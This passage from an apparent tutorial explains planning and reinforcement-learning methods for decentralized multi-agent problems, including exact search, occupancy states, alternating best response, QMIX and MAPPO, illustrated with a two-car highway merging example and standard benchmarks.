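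The information also has to arrive promptly. Bernstein and colleagues cite a tractable method from 1982 by Hsu and Marcus for agents who share state information at every step, even if it takes one step to arrive. If the agents share only every $K$ steps, a method by Ooi and colleagues still works, but its state space grows doubly exponentially with $K$. If sending a message lowers the shared reward, communication doesn't make the problem easier in the worst case either, according to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, because the agents have to decide when a message is worth sending. A fleet with a fast and reliable radio link could come close to sharing information at every step, but a human driver in the next lane wouldn't be on that link.

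### When cars are interchangeable

Karabulut and Braun use symmetry to reduce the computation needed to plan for many agents. Suppose 12 agents each choose action $a$ or $b$, and only the number of agents choosing each action matters. There are 495 ways for eight agents to choose $a$ and four to choose $b$, but a planner can treat them all as one case.

An earlier method by Braun and colleagues from 2022 counted actions and observations in this way. It made the model smaller, but it also defined policies in terms of those counts, and the number of policies exploded. Karabulut and Braun keep ordinary local policies and count how many agents follow each one. With $N$ interchangeable agents and $p$ local policies, the number of cases is

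$$\binom{N+p-1}{N} \quad\text{instead of}\quad p^N.$$

With two actions, two observations and two steps, each agent has eight local policies. Twelve agents then have about 69 billion joint policies, but only 50,388 different counts of how many agents follow each local policy. The method gives the same best value as solving the ordinary Dec-POMDP, and its running time grows polynomially with the number of agents.

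That guarantee holds for a fixed horizon, fixed numbers of actions and observations, and a fixed, small number of groups of interchangeable agents. The horizon remains a serious obstacle because $p$ grows doubly exponentially with it. In two-step Dec-Tiger, each of the two agents has 27 local policies, so counting only reduces 729 joint policies to 378. Karabulut and Braun conclude that the method is worthwhile only when there are many more agents than actions and observations.

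Agents in the same group must also have the same actions and observations, and swapping their actions or observations must leave every transition probability, observation probability and reward unchanged. Cars following each other usually fail this test. If the car in front brakes while the one behind accelerates, they may collide, but if they swap actions, they move apart. Identical robotaxis choosing between Pigou's two roads could pass, as long as the state records only how many taxis are on each road. At the ramp, the merging car and the lane car have different roles, so each would be in its own group. Counting would still leave all 16 joint policies to compare.

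## How to choose a planning algorithm

A modeller who has written down all nine components of a Dec-POMDP can compute a joint policy before any agent acts. With only a simulator, the agents have to learn their policies by trial and error. The most computationally intensive planning algorithms find the best joint policy, while the least intensive ones guarantee only that no agent can improve the result by changing its policy alone.

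### Searching through unfinished policies

Multi-agent A\* (MAA\*), which Szer, Charpillet and Zilberstein introduced in 2005, builds joint policies piece by piece. It keeps a queue of partial policies, which specify actions for some observation histories and leave the rest open. For each partial policy $\varphi$, it computes an upper bound $Q(\varphi)$ that no completion can exceed:

$$Q(\varphi) \ge \max_{\pi \text{ completes } \varphi} V(\pi).$$

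The search repeatedly takes the partial policy with the highest bound, extends it in every possible way, and puts the results back in the queue. For a complete policy, the bound is its value. Once a complete policy has the highest bound in the queue, no remaining policy can have a higher value, so the search stops.

A planner can compute an upper bound on the best achievable value by assuming that the agents have more information than they do. Assuming that they all see the state turns the rest of the problem into an MDP, and assuming that they share all their observations turns it into a POMDP. Extra information can't lower the best achievable value, because the agents could ignore it.

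The original algorithm extends a policy one whole step at a time, choosing an action for every history that any agent might have at that step. At the fourth step of Dec-Tiger, the two-door test problem from the previous section, each agent has eight histories and three actions, so a single partial policy has $3^{16}$, or about 43 million, extensions. The small-step version that Koops and colleagues build on fixes one action for one history at a time, so each partial policy has only three extensions. This makes the search tree deeper, but the planner can drop a bad choice before combining it with millions of others.

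### The first steps on the merging example

In the merging example, small-step search chooses four actions in order: the merging car's action if it needs a gap, its action if it doesn't, the lane car's action after reading "signal", and its action after reading "no signal". To compute the upper bound, we can let the lane car know whether the merging car needs a gap wherever the lane car's action hasn't been chosen yet.

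Before the lane car has any fixed action, every bound is 1.50, because a lane car that knows about the need has no use for the signal. The bounds therefore can't tell a useful signal from a useless one, and the search has to extend all four of the merging car's policies. The third decision produces the first differences:

| Merging car's policy | Bound if the lane car opens on "signal" | Bound if it keeps its speed on "signal" |
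|---|---|---|
| **Signals only if in need** | 1.45 | 0.15 |
| **Signals only if not in need** | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| **Always signals** | 1.05 | 0.15 |
| **Never signals** | 1.45 | 1.35 |

The first 1.45 is the bound when the lane car opens on "signal", which it wrongly observes in 10% of the encounters without a need. After "no signal", the car is still assumed to know the truth, so it opens exactly when it should. It therefore opens in every encounter with a need and in 10% of the others, which gives 1.50 − 0.05 = 1.45.

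The search next extends the two partial policies with a bound of 1.45 and then the two with 1.35. This yields eight complete policies, and the best are the two conventions worth 1.30. The remaining bounds, 1.05 and 0.15, are lower than 1.30, so the search stops without evaluating the other eight policies. The original version would have evaluated all 16, because each of the merging car's four policies starts with a bound of 1.50.

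Signalling and silence are symmetric, so a planner could save more work by fixing in advance that a car in need signals. It would then have to evaluate only two complete policies.

### Tighter bounds and merged histories

A loose bound makes almost every partial policy look promising. In Dec-Tiger, agents who could see the tiger would collect 20 at every step, which gives an upper bound of 2,000 for a horizon of 100. The best policy that Koops and colleagues found for that horizon is worth 170.9. RS-MAA\*, a small-step planner from 2023, uses tighter bounds, which assume that the agents' joint observations are revealed only once, and computes them by solving shorter versions of the problem.

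The planner can also reduce the number of decisions by merging histories. *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek, 2014) describes how to do this without losing the best policy. Two histories of one agent can share an action if they imply the same probabilities for the state and for what the other agents have observed. In Dec-Tiger, if both agents have listened three times, only the number of "left" readings matters, not their order, so each agent's eight histories collapse into four. This reduces the possible extensions at the fourth step from 43 million to 6,561.

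Whether histories can be merged depends on the policies chosen so far. If the merging car always signals, the probability that it has a need is 0.5 after either of the lane car's readings, so the lane car can use the same decision for both. If the merging car signals only when it has a need, the probability is 0.9 after one reading and 0.1 after the other, so the readings have to stay separate.

*A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray, 2026) calls RS-MAA\* the state-of-the-art exact algorithm. The horizons it can handle vary a lot between problems. On 12-step Dec-Tiger, its upper bound equals the value of a known policy, 20.76, which proves that policy optimal. But Koops and colleagues could get bounds from it only up to horizon 10 on box pushing, where two robots must push a large box together, and up to horizon 6 on a small grid problem.

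Al-Husseini and colleagues extend the search to agents who can communicate some of the time. Their model tracks how long each agent must wait before it can next share information, and agents who can share at the same moment pool their histories. The wait can depend on the state and on the agents' actions, which would suit cars whose radio link drops out behind a building. They tested the method on modified versions of four standard problems and on a medical evacuation at sea, but not on road traffic.

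### A planner who sees nothing

Unlike a lone driver, a driver with a partner can't replace the observation history with a belief about the state. But a planner that chooses all the policies in advance can summarize the past by calculating how likely the agents are to receive each combination of observations.

This summary is called the occupancy state. It is a probability distribution over states and joint observation histories, given the policies chosen for the steps so far. Let $\eta_t(s,\bar o)$ be the probability that, at step $t$, the state is $s$ and the joint history is $\bar o$. If $\delta_t$ specifies an action for every history each agent might have at that step, the next occupancy state is

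$$\eta_{t+1}(s',\bar o o) = \sum_s \eta_t(s,\bar o)\, T(s' \mid s,\delta_t(\bar o))\, O(o \mid \delta_t(\bar o),s').$$

Nothing in this update is random from the planner's point of view. The expected reward at each step also depends only on $\eta_t$ and $\delta_t$, so the planner can work backwards as in an MDP:

$$V_t(\eta_t) = \max_{\delta_t}\Big[\sum_{s,\bar o} \eta_t(s,\bar o)\,R(s,\delta_t(\bar o)) + V_{t+1}(\eta_{t+1})\Big].$$

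In the merging example, suppose the planner has decided that the merging car signals only in need. The occupancy state before the lane car acts is then:

| | Lane car reads "signal" | Lane car reads "no signal" |
|---|---|---|
| **In need** | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| **Not in need** | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Opening on "signal" contributes 0.45 × 3 − 0.05 × 1 = 1.30. Opening on "no signal" contributes 0.05 × 3 − 0.45 × 1 = −0.30, so the lane car should keep its speed in that case. This occupancy state is worth 1.30. If the merging car always signals, opening contributes 0.90 on "signal" and 0.10 on "no signal", so the lane car should open in both cases, for a total of 1.00. The planner then goes back one step and compares the values of the merging car's four policies, which are 1.30, 1.30, 1.00 and 1.00.

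The planner doesn't have to model what one car believes about the other's beliefs, because the occupancy state includes both cars' histories. The drawback is the size of the occupancy state. Dec-Tiger has more than a million joint histories after ten observations. The number of choices for $\delta_t$ grows even faster, since each one has to cover every history. *Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* (2026) applies the same idea to games between opponents and has the same problem with the number of choices.

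### Choosing for one agent at a time

*Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (Peralez, Delage and colleagues, 2024) reduces this number by having the planner choose for one agent at a time. The planner picks actions for all of agent 1's histories, updates the occupancy state to include them, and then picks agent 2's actions. The agents still act simultaneously when they carry out the policy, and neither sees the other's choice. In principle, the planner can still find the best joint policy, because the best pair of choices is also agent 1's best choice followed by agent 2's best reply.

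The planner needs fewer calculations because the value function is the maximum of a set of linear functions of the occupancy state. Peralez and colleagues prove that this holds even when the planner chooses for one agent at a time. For each linear function, the planner can pick the agent's best action separately for every history. At the fourth step of Dec-Tiger, it compares three actions for each of eight histories, or 24 calculations per agent for each linear function, instead of comparing 43 million joint choices. The occupancy state remains just as large, and a problem with $n$ agents has $n$ times as many planning steps.

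With a one-hour limit, this sequential version found a policy worth 2,366.2 on 100-step box pushing, while the same algorithm with joint choices reached 1,895.2. The difference was larger with more agents. In a problem where robots collect cans for recycling, the sequential version planned ten steps for seven robots, but the version with joint choices ran out of time even when planning only two steps.

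The paper's title says "optimally" because the algorithm approaches an optimal policy as its running time grows without limit. One of the paper's results shows that an hour isn't always enough to find one. For Dec-Tiger with five agents, the algorithm found a four-step policy worth 3.84 and an eight-step policy worth −5.43. The team loses 2 per step when every agent listens, so following the four-step policy and then listening four times would be worth −4.16, which means the eight-step policy isn't optimal.

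Planning one agent at a time is easier still when information flows in one direction. In *Solving Hierarchical Information-Sharing Dec-POMDPs*, Peralez, Delage and colleagues (2024) study teams in which each agent knows everything the agent below it knows. In their driving example, each vehicle in a platoon passes all its data to the one behind. The planner can then choose a separate action for each history, starting with the lead vehicle, without losing the best joint policy. Two cars that meet at a merge don't fit this pattern, because each has information the other lacks.

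### Short memories and pruned searches

Koops and colleagues give up the guarantee of an optimal policy to plan much further ahead. Their policy-finding version of A\* bases each agent's actions on its last few observations, usually two or three. It also limits how many partial policies it extends at each step, discarding those that have made the least progress when there are too many. These limits guarantee that it finishes with a complete policy if it has enough memory.

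A second algorithm computes an upper bound on the value of the best policy by assuming that the agents see the state once every few steps. This assumption gives them less extra information than showing them the state at every step, and it divides a long problem into short ones that the planner can solve. The optimal value must lie between the value of the policy and this upper bound.

The table shows the results for a horizon of 100. In the Mars problem, two rovers examine four sites, two of which require both rovers to drill at the same time. The last column shows how much better the best possible policy could be than the one the algorithm found.

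| Problem | Value of the policy found | Best upper bound | Upper bound with the state always visible | Largest possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box pushing | 2,433.5 | 2,453.4 | 2,628.1 | 0.8% |
| Mars rovers | 234.1 | 265.7 | 289.0 | 14% |
| Dec-Tiger | 170.9 | 206.4 | 2,000 | 21% |
| Grid | 76.0 | 97.6 | 98.8 | 28% |

The box-pushing policy is close to the best possible, so no other planner can improve on it much. A large gap between a policy's value and the bound is harder to interpret, because the policy could be poor or the bound could be loose. For the Mars rovers, a poor policy explains at least part of the gap, since the sequential planner of Peralez and colleagues later found a better one, worth 255.2.

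In Dec-Tiger, showing the agents the state every few steps gives a very loose upper bound of 436.7, because they can open the treasure's door as soon as they see the state. The tighter bound of 206.4 in the table comes from RS-MAA\*, which can produce an upper bound for this problem even when it can't finish the search.

A longer memory can allow better policies, but it makes them harder to find. For 100-step Dec-Tiger, Koops and colleagues got a value of 169.3 with a memory of two observations. With three observations and the same kind of estimate guiding the search, the value fell to 15.4, while a different estimate raised it to 170.9. A memory of four made the search too large, although they note that better policies with that much memory are known for some horizons.

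Published guarantees also need checking. FB-HSVI, a 2016 planner by Dibangoye and colleagues, is meant to come within 0.01 of the optimum. For ten-step box pushing, its result implied that no policy could be worth more than 223.75, but Koops and colleagues found one worth 224.28. They checked their policies' values with a separate program. A modeller can also check a policy's value with the formula for $V(\pi)$, since evaluating a policy is much easier than finding one.

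### Taking turns to improve

Alternating best response is much simpler. The planner starts with any joint policy, holds every agent's policy fixed except one, and finds the best policy for that agent. It then moves on to the next agent, and stops when no agent's policy can be improved. Nair, Tambe and colleagues call this method Joint Equilibrium-based Search for Policies (JESP) in *Taming Decentralized POMDPs*, the paper that introduced Dec-Tiger.

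When agents take turns optimizing their policies, each turn is a single-agent problem because the partners' policies are fixed. The agent's belief covers the state and its partners' observation histories. The team's value never falls from one turn to the next, so the process must end at a person-by-person optimum, where no agent can improve the team's value by changing only its own policy. That value may be well below the value of the best joint policy.

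The small game from Sinha and colleagues, mentioned earlier, shows when this happens. Its shared payoffs are:

| | Agent 2 chooses a | Agent 2 chooses b |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 chooses a** | 2 | −10 |
| **Agent 1 chooses b** | −10 | 6 |

Suppose agent 2 initially chooses a with probability $p$. Agent 1 expects $2p - 10(1-p)$ from a and $-10p + 6(1-p)$ from b, so it prefers a whenever $p$ is above 4/7. At $p = 0.9$, the expected payoffs are 0.8 and −8.4, so both agents settle on a and receive 2, although they would receive 6 if both chose b.

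Nair and colleagues suggest restarting from random policies. If $p$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a single run ends at the worse pair 43% of the time, but five independent runs all end there only 1.4% of the time. Restarts work well here because more than half of starting points lead to the best outcome, but that share could be tiny in a larger problem.

The order in which the agents improve their policies can matter too. Suppose the merging car signals in 60% of encounters with a need and 40% of those without, and the lane car opens on 60% of "signal" readings and 40% of "no signal" readings. If the merging car improves its policy first, it signals only when there is a need, the lane car learns to follow the signal, and they reach 1.30.

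If the lane car goes first, it calculates that there is a need in 42% of the encounters where it reads "no signal". Opening is worthwhile when that probability is above 25%, so it always opens. The signal then makes no difference, so the merging car has no reason to change its signaling, and planning stops at 1.00.

### Optimism and smaller steps

In April 2026, Sinha and colleagues proposed two changes that make such traps less likely. The first is to have each agent shift its policy only part of the way towards its best response. In the merging example, if the lane car updates first but shifts only halfway, it opens a gap on 80% of "signal" readings and 70% of "no signal" readings. The signal still affects the lane car's behaviour, so the merging car starts using it more consistently. By the lane car's third update, "no signal" implies only an 18% chance that the merging car needs a gap,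 and the lane car begins to keep its speed. The cars' shared reward then approaches 1.30.

The second change is to make the planner optimistic at first. Instead of the expected return $\mathbb{E}[X]$, it maximises

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda X}\big],$$

where a positive $\lambda$ gives extra weight to high returns. In the payoff table above, with $p = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 1$, agent 1 scores a at 1.89 and b at 3.70. It therefore chooses b despite the 90% chance of getting −10, agent 2 follows, and they reach 6.

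This optimism would be dangerous in a driver on the road, but it applies only during planning, before anyone acts. The planner gradually lowers $\lambda$ to zero, so by the end it is maximising the ordinary expected return. Sinha and colleagues call the combined method risk-seeking conservative policy iteration (RS-CPI).

On 100-step box pushing, the two changes together produced a policy with a value of 2,352.2. Neither change alone exceeded 772 with the same settings. On Dec-Tiger, full steps produced a policy in which the agents always listened, with or without the optimism.

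RS-CPI gives each agent a fixed number of memory states instead of a list of recent observations. At every step, the agent uses its memory state and latest observation to choose an action and its next memory state. The computation grows only polynomially with the number of actions, observations and memory states each agent has, and with the number of environment states. For 20-step Dec-Tiger, RS-CPI found policies with values of −31.77 with one memory state, 27.63 with two and 31.58 with three. An agent with one memory state has no memory, so it can't combine two readings before opening a door.

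More memory doesn't always raise the value. Over 50 steps, going from three memory states to four lowered it from 71.64 to 69.71. Agents with four states can do everything that agents with three can, so the decline must come from the search. RS-CPI's guarantee is also weaker than JESP's. When RS-CPI stops, no agent can gain by changing what it does at a single step, but an agent might still gain by changing several steps together.

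### Checking a result against a simple plan

The previous section's listen-twice plan for three-step Dec-Tiger, worth 5.19, is a useful test. It treats left and right alike, so the tiger is still equally likely to be behind either door when the plan ends. The agents can therefore forget what they heard and start again.

Repeating this plan 33 times and listening once at the end takes 100 steps and is worth about 169.3. It needs only two memory states, because each agent remembers only one earlier reading. RS-CPI found policies worth 120.3 with two states and 152.0 with four, so most of its shortfall comes from the search rather than from a lack of memory.

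For 20 steps, the agents could carry out the three-step plan four times and then follow the best eight-step policy, which has a value of 12.22. The total value is 32.98, which is higher than the results from FB-HSVI (28.75), the pruned search of Koops and colleagues (29.12), the sequential planner (30.37) and RS-CPI with three memory states (31.58).

A modeller can check a traffic planner in the same way, by comparing its result with that of a simple rule such as "always open a gap". If the planner does worse than the rule, it has failed, even if it has a theoretical guarantee.

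### How far the benchmarks are from a driving scene

A horizon of 100 steps covers ten seconds of driving if each step is a tenth of a second, but the 100-step benchmarks are easier than their length suggests. In box pushing, the robots can reach the large box and push it in three steps, after which the problem starts over. Sinha and colleagues also found that robots with no memory can earn 2,228.6 over 100 steps, about 92% of the best known value. They conclude that the field needs benchmarks in which agents have to remember more.

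Drivers need memory. If a car stores only its last three observations and receives one every tenth of a second, it no longer has a record of an indicator that stopped blinking half a second ago. RS-CPI's memory states suit driving better because one of them can represent "the other car has signalled" for as long as necessary.

The number of possible situations is a bigger obstacle. A robot in box pushing has four actions and five possible observations, whereas a car in the Nocturne simulator has 630 actions, and there can be 20 cars. All of these planners also need a finite list of states. If we divide 100 metres of road into one-metre cells and allow 20 speeds, one car has 2,000 combinations of position and speed, two cars have 4 million, and three have 8 billion, without including anything about their drivers.

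Exact planning is realistic for a very coarse scene. RS-MAA\* solved eight-step Dec-Tiger in about a second, and that problem has exactly as many joint policies as the previous section's example of two cars that decide once a second for eight seconds. The traffic scene would probably take longer, because it has more states and fewer histories that can be merged. But a modeller could use the exact solution to check a faster method before applying it to a more detailed scene.

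### Guarantees, reach and signs of failure

| Method | Guarantee | Reach in the experiments | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact search (RS-MAA\*) | The best joint policy, if the search finishes | 12 steps on Dec-Tiger; bounds up to 10 on box pushing and 6 on the grid | Memory or time runs out while partial policies still have the highest bounds |
| Sequential central planning | Approaches the best joint policy as running time grows | 100 steps with two agents, 10 steps with up to seven | A long plan is worth less than a short one followed by waiting |
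| Short memory and pruning | A complete policy within a fixed number of extensions, if memory allows; a separate algorithm gives an upper bound | 100 steps on most problems, 2,000 on the easiest | The gap to the upper bound is wide, or a longer memory lowers the value |
| Alternating best response (JESP) | No agent can gain by changing its policy alone | Depends on how hard each agent's own problem is | Different starting policies or turn orders give different values |
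| Optimism and smaller steps (RS-CPI) | No agent can gain by changing a single step of its policy | 100 steps on most problems, 2,000 on can recycling | More memory states lower the value, or a simple repeated plan does better |

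## How to train a team policy in a driving simulator

The planners in the previous section need a finite list of states and the probability of every transition, but a driving simulator provides neither. It takes the cars' actions, advances the traffic by a fraction of a second, and returns new observations and a reward. A learning algorithm runs the simulator thousands of times and estimates which actions lead to high returns. It stores these estimates in neural networks, which give similar outputs for similar traffic scenes, so a car doesn't need a separate table entry for every observation history.

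The simplest approach is to let each car learn on its own and treat the others as part of the traffic. But the others are learning too, so the traffic keeps changing. If the lane car tries a random action that closes a gap, the merging car may wrongly learn to avoid merging there. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) says that independent learners often fail because they receive rewards caused by teammates they can't observe.

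### More information in training than on the road

Most current methods avoid part of this problem through centralised training with decentralised execution. In a typical version, training and deployment go as follows:

1. **Collect.** The simulator runs the scene while each car chooses actions from its own observation history. The trainer records everyone's observations and actions, the reward and the full state.
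2. **Evaluate.** A network called the critic estimates the expected return. It can use the full state and all the cars' observations and actions.
3. **Update.** The algorithm makes actions more likely if they led to higher returns than the critic predicted. Each car's policy still takes only that car's own history as input.
4. **Deploy.** The designer discards the critic and installs the policy network in each car.

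In the merging example, the critic's input can include whether the merging car needs a gap, but the lane car's policy receives only "signal" or "no signal". *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that a critic may use central information because the agents don't use the critic during execution. If the lane car's policy also received the need as an input, it would learn to ignore the signal, and on the road, without that input, it couldn't tell whether the merging car needs a gap.

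Amato traces the idea back to Dec-POMDP planning and team theory, where one planner works out every agent's policy in advance. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) calls it the dominant approach in current research but notes that it needs central infrastructure during training, which may be impractical where data are private. A single robotaxi company can easily train its whole fleet together, but two rival manufacturers would have to share their software or data to do the same.

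### VDN: adding up the cars' scores

Value decomposition trains a joint action-value function, $Q(\bar o, a)$. This is the return the team can expect if the cars have joint history $\bar o$, take joint action $a$ and then continue with their best-scoring actions. A car on the road can't use this function directly, because it doesn't know the other cars' histories. Value decomposition networks (VDN), which Sunehag and colleagues introduced, therefore approximate the function by a sum with one term per car:

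$$Q(\bar o, a) \approx \sum_i Q_i(\bar o_i, a_i).$$

Each term $Q_i$ in the sum depends only on car $i$'s history and action. The sum is highest when every car picks the action that maximizes its own $Q_i$, so no central computer has to compare all the joint actions.

Training adjusts the networks to reduce the squared error

$$\Big(r + \gamma \sum_i \max_{a_i'} Q_i(\bar o_i', a_i') - \sum_i Q_i(\bar o_i, a_i)\Big)^2,$$

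where $r$ is the team's reward for the step and $\bar o_i'$ is car $i$'s history one step later. The individual terms never receive rewards of their own. Amato points out that $Q_i$ is therefore not a forecast of car $i$'s return, since only the sum has to match anything.

Sunehag and colleagues tested the method on pairs of agents in small mazes, where each agent saw only two squares to either side and four ahead. It did much better than independent learning and also beat a single learner that controlled both agents. The single learner often produced one active agent and one "lazy" one. They compare the lazy agent to the weaker player on a football team rewarded for goals. When that player shoots, the team usually does worse, so the player learns to stop shooting and never improves.

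### QMIX: a more flexible combination

In QMIX, Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replace the sum with a mixing network. The network can combine the cars' scores in any way, provided that raising one car's score never lowers the total:

$$Q_{tot} = f(Q_1,\dots,Q_n; s), \qquad \frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0.$$

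The mixing network uses only non-negative weights, so raising one car's score never lowers the team's score. A second network computes those weights from the state, so the same scores can combine differently in light and heavy traffic. The designer discards both networks after training because each car can choose its own highest-scoring action without them.

In one of Rashid and colleagues' examples, two agents each choose A or B. The team gets 0 if both choose A, 1 if they differ and 8 if both choose B. The closest approximation that sums one value per agent gives −1.5, 2.5 and 6.5, while QMIX can represent the payoffs exactly.

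Both methods need a single team reward, because they compare one prediction with one number. If the cars have different rewards, a programmer can add them up and run QMIX, but each car will then learn to maximise the sum instead of its own reward.

### Why right of way is hard for both methods

Rashid and colleagues warn that QMIX can't accurately represent situations where one agent's best action depends on what another does at the same time. Deciding who goes first at a merge is such a situation. The table shows how closely each method can fit the summed payoffs from the background section if the training data contain all four outcomes equally often.

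| Main-road car | Ramp car | Team reward | Closest sum (VDN) | Closest monotone mix (QMIX) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes | Goes | −20 | −12.5 | −20 |
| Goes | Yields | 6 | −1.5 | 3.33 |
| Yields | Goes | 4 | −3.5 | 3.33 |
| Yields | Yields | 0 | 7.5 | 3.33 |

With the VDN fit, both cars yield and earn 0, although they could have earned 6. QMIX predicts the same value for three of the outcomes, but each car still scores yielding above going because yielding prevents the crash when the other car goes. So both cars yield with QMIX too.

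The fit also depends on how the cars explore. If both cars have learned to yield and go only 5% of the time, going looks better than yielding in the resulting data, both for the main-road car (an average team reward of 4.7 against 0.2) and for the ramp car (2.8 against 0.3). VDN and the closest QMIX fit to these data then favour going for both cars, which would make them crash. Only one outcome in 400 is a crash, so crashes carry little weight in either fit. Rashid and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Mahajan and colleagues, which found that more random exploration makes QMIX's limitation worse.

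Amato describes several extensions, including Weighted QMIX and QPLEX. Weighted QMIX tolerates an inaccurate fit for poor actions in order to fit good ones accurately. Some choice of weights always recovers the best policy, but the proof that an idealised version converges covers only fully observed problems. QPLEX can represent any case where the cars' individual best choices together make up the best joint action, although it still has to learn the right values.

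Mistakes are usually easier to correct in a real merge than in the table, because cars make many decisions per second. If the main-road car starts to accelerate, the ramp car can detect this and brake.

### MAPPO: separate policies with a common critic

Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly. Multi-agent proximal policy optimisation (MAPPO) is the best known of those with a common critic. After each step, it calculates an advantage $A$, which measures how much better things went than the critic predicted. If $\rho_i$ is the new probability of car $i$'s action divided by its old probability, the update increases the average of

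$$\min\big(\rho_i A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i, 1-c, 1+c)\,A\big).$$

The clip function keeps $\rho_i$ between $1-c$ and $1+c$. With $c = 0.2$, a good action that had a probability of 0.5 gains nothing from going above 0.6 in one round of updates. This limits how much a lucky run can change the policy.

In the merging example, suppose the merging car signals only when it needs a gap and the lane car usually follows the signal. The critic's reward estimate is about 2.7 when the merging car needs a gap and about −0.1 when it doesn't. Opening a gap has an advantage of about 0.3 in the first case and −0.9 in the second. Without the critic, much of the variation in reward would come from whether the merging car needed a gap, and the lane car would need more trials to learn what its own action contributed.

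*The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) compared MAPPO with QMIX and with IPPO, a version of MAPPO whose critic receives only local information. In a StarCraft battle of 27 units against 30, teams trained with MAPPO won 94% of games, compared with 70% for IPPO and 39% for QMIX. In a simulated football exercise with three attackers, MAPPO teams scored in 88% of attempts and QMIX teams in 8%.

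On most of the StarCraft maps, however, IPPO did about as well as MAPPO, so central information doesn't always help. It helped more clearly in five-player Hanabi, a card game, where the average score was 23.0 with the central critic and 20.8 without it. None of these tests involved traffic.

Yu and colleagues assume a common reward, but MAPPO's update also runs when each car has its own reward and advantage, so readers can't tell from the algorithm's name which kind of reward a study used.

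### No guarantee of the best joint policy

Neither family guarantees the best joint policy. VDN and QMIX may be unable to represent the true values, and Rashid and colleagues note that policy-gradient methods can get stuck at a local optimum. In the merging example, training can stop at 1.00 instead of 1.30, as alternating best response can.

These methods also provide no upper bound on the team's reward, so a modeller can't tell from a flat training curve how much reward the team is missing. It helps to train from several random starting points, compare the results with a simple rule such as "always open a gap", and solve a coarser version of the scene exactly. Cars from separate training runs can adopt opposite conventions, so a modeller who plans to mix them should measure their cross-play score, the reward they earn when driving together.

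### One car's share of the team reward

When all the cars receive the same reward, each must work out how much of it was due to its own action. This is the credit assignment problem, and it gets harder as the number of cars grows.

Suppose each of $n$ cars independently chooses between two actions with equal probability, and one action adds 1 to the team's reward while the other adds nothing. Each car's contribution has a variance of 1/4, so the total reward has a variance of $n/4$, and one car accounts for $1/n$ of it. If a car compares the average team reward after each action over $N$ trials, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{(n-1)/N}$. The true difference is 1, which equals two standard errors after $4(n-1)$ trials.

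| Number of cars | Share of the variation due to one car | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 4 |
| 8 | 12.5% | 28 |
| 16 | 6.3% | 60 |
| 30 | 3.3% | 116 |

Averaging the cars' scores instead of adding them doesn't help, because it shrinks the signal and the noise equally.

The problem is worse when a scene has many steps. If 16 cars keep choosing like this for a long time, with a discount factor of 0.99, one action accounts for only about 1/800 of the variation in the return that follows it. Short steps also make each action's effect smaller. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Differential Reward*, calculate that after a tenth of a second, a car accelerating at 1 m/s² is only 5 millimetres ahead of one that held its speed. Random variation in traffic can easily hide that difference.

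### Giving each car a clearer signal

Value decomposition addresses the problem of dividing credit for a shared reward among agents. According to *Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* (2023), a value decomposition network (VDN) learns to credit each agent according to how well that agent's observation and action predict the team's return.

Another common remedy is to give each car the average reward of the cars near it. If the average covers five cars, each accounts for a fifth of the variation, however many others are on the road. Peng and colleagues' CoPO method gives each car a weighted mix of its own reward and its neighbours', and adjusts the weights to improve the result for everyone.

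In the section on shared rewards, a car could slow down, taking a penalty of 3 but reducing the danger penalty by 2 for both itself and its neighbour. Its own reward would fall by 1, but the average of the two cars' rewards would rise by 0.5, so training on the neighbour average favours slowing down. However, an average over nearby cars leaves out a queue forming 300 metres back. The cars also no longer share one reward, because each has different neighbours.

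A difference reward avoids both problems. It subtracts what the team would have received if car $i$ had taken some default action $d_i$:

$$D_i = R(s,a) - R\big(s,(d_i,a_{-i})\big).$$

If the car above holds its speed by default, it gets 1 for slowing down, the same amount the team gains. In the two-action calculation, the other cars' contributions cancel, leaving no noise. For a single decision, the subtracted term doesn't depend on what car $i$ does, so the team reward is an exact potential for the difference rewards. To keep this property over a whole scene, the trainer has to rerun the scene with car $i$ following a default policy throughout. Sunehag and colleagues note that difference rewards can be impractical because they require knowledge of the system's state. A simulator can supply the state, but the reruns take time.

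COMA, which Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, uses a critic to estimate the comparison instead:

$$A_i = Q(s,a) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid \bar o_i)\, Q\big(s,(a_i',a_{-i})\big).$$

The second term is the value the critic predicts if car $i$ acts as it usually would while everyone else's actions stay the same. Subtracting it reduces noise without changing what the team maximises. However, Rashid and colleagues say that training a fully centralised critic becomes impractical with more than a handful of agents.

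Han and colleagues add two terms to the reward. The first rewards improvements in the overall traffic situation from one step to the next, and they prove that adding this term leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The second rewards an action for its immediate effect and gives a stronger signal, but the proof doesn't cover it, so poorly chosen weights could change which policy is optimal.

### How to read the reward in a driving paper

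If the stated objective or the learning rule indexes the reward by car, the cars might not share one reward, though the indexed rewards may still be identical.

Two studies of motorway merging reward the cars differently. In *Partial Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe Multi-Agent Control*, Bin Mohaya and Seiler (2026) train 16 cars with QMIX and one common reward. In *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging*, Shi, Pei and colleagues (2025) train four cars, each with its own critic and its own reward $r_i$. Both studies call their problem a Dec-POMDP, as do Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *COIN*, where each car receives its own reward plus the average reward of all cars.

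| Study | Name of the model | What each car learns from | Reward structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin Mohaya and Seiler | Dec-POMDP | One number: traffic terms plus every car's individual terms | Shared |
| Shi and colleagues | Dec-POMDP | Its own reward | Separate, unless all the rewards are identical |
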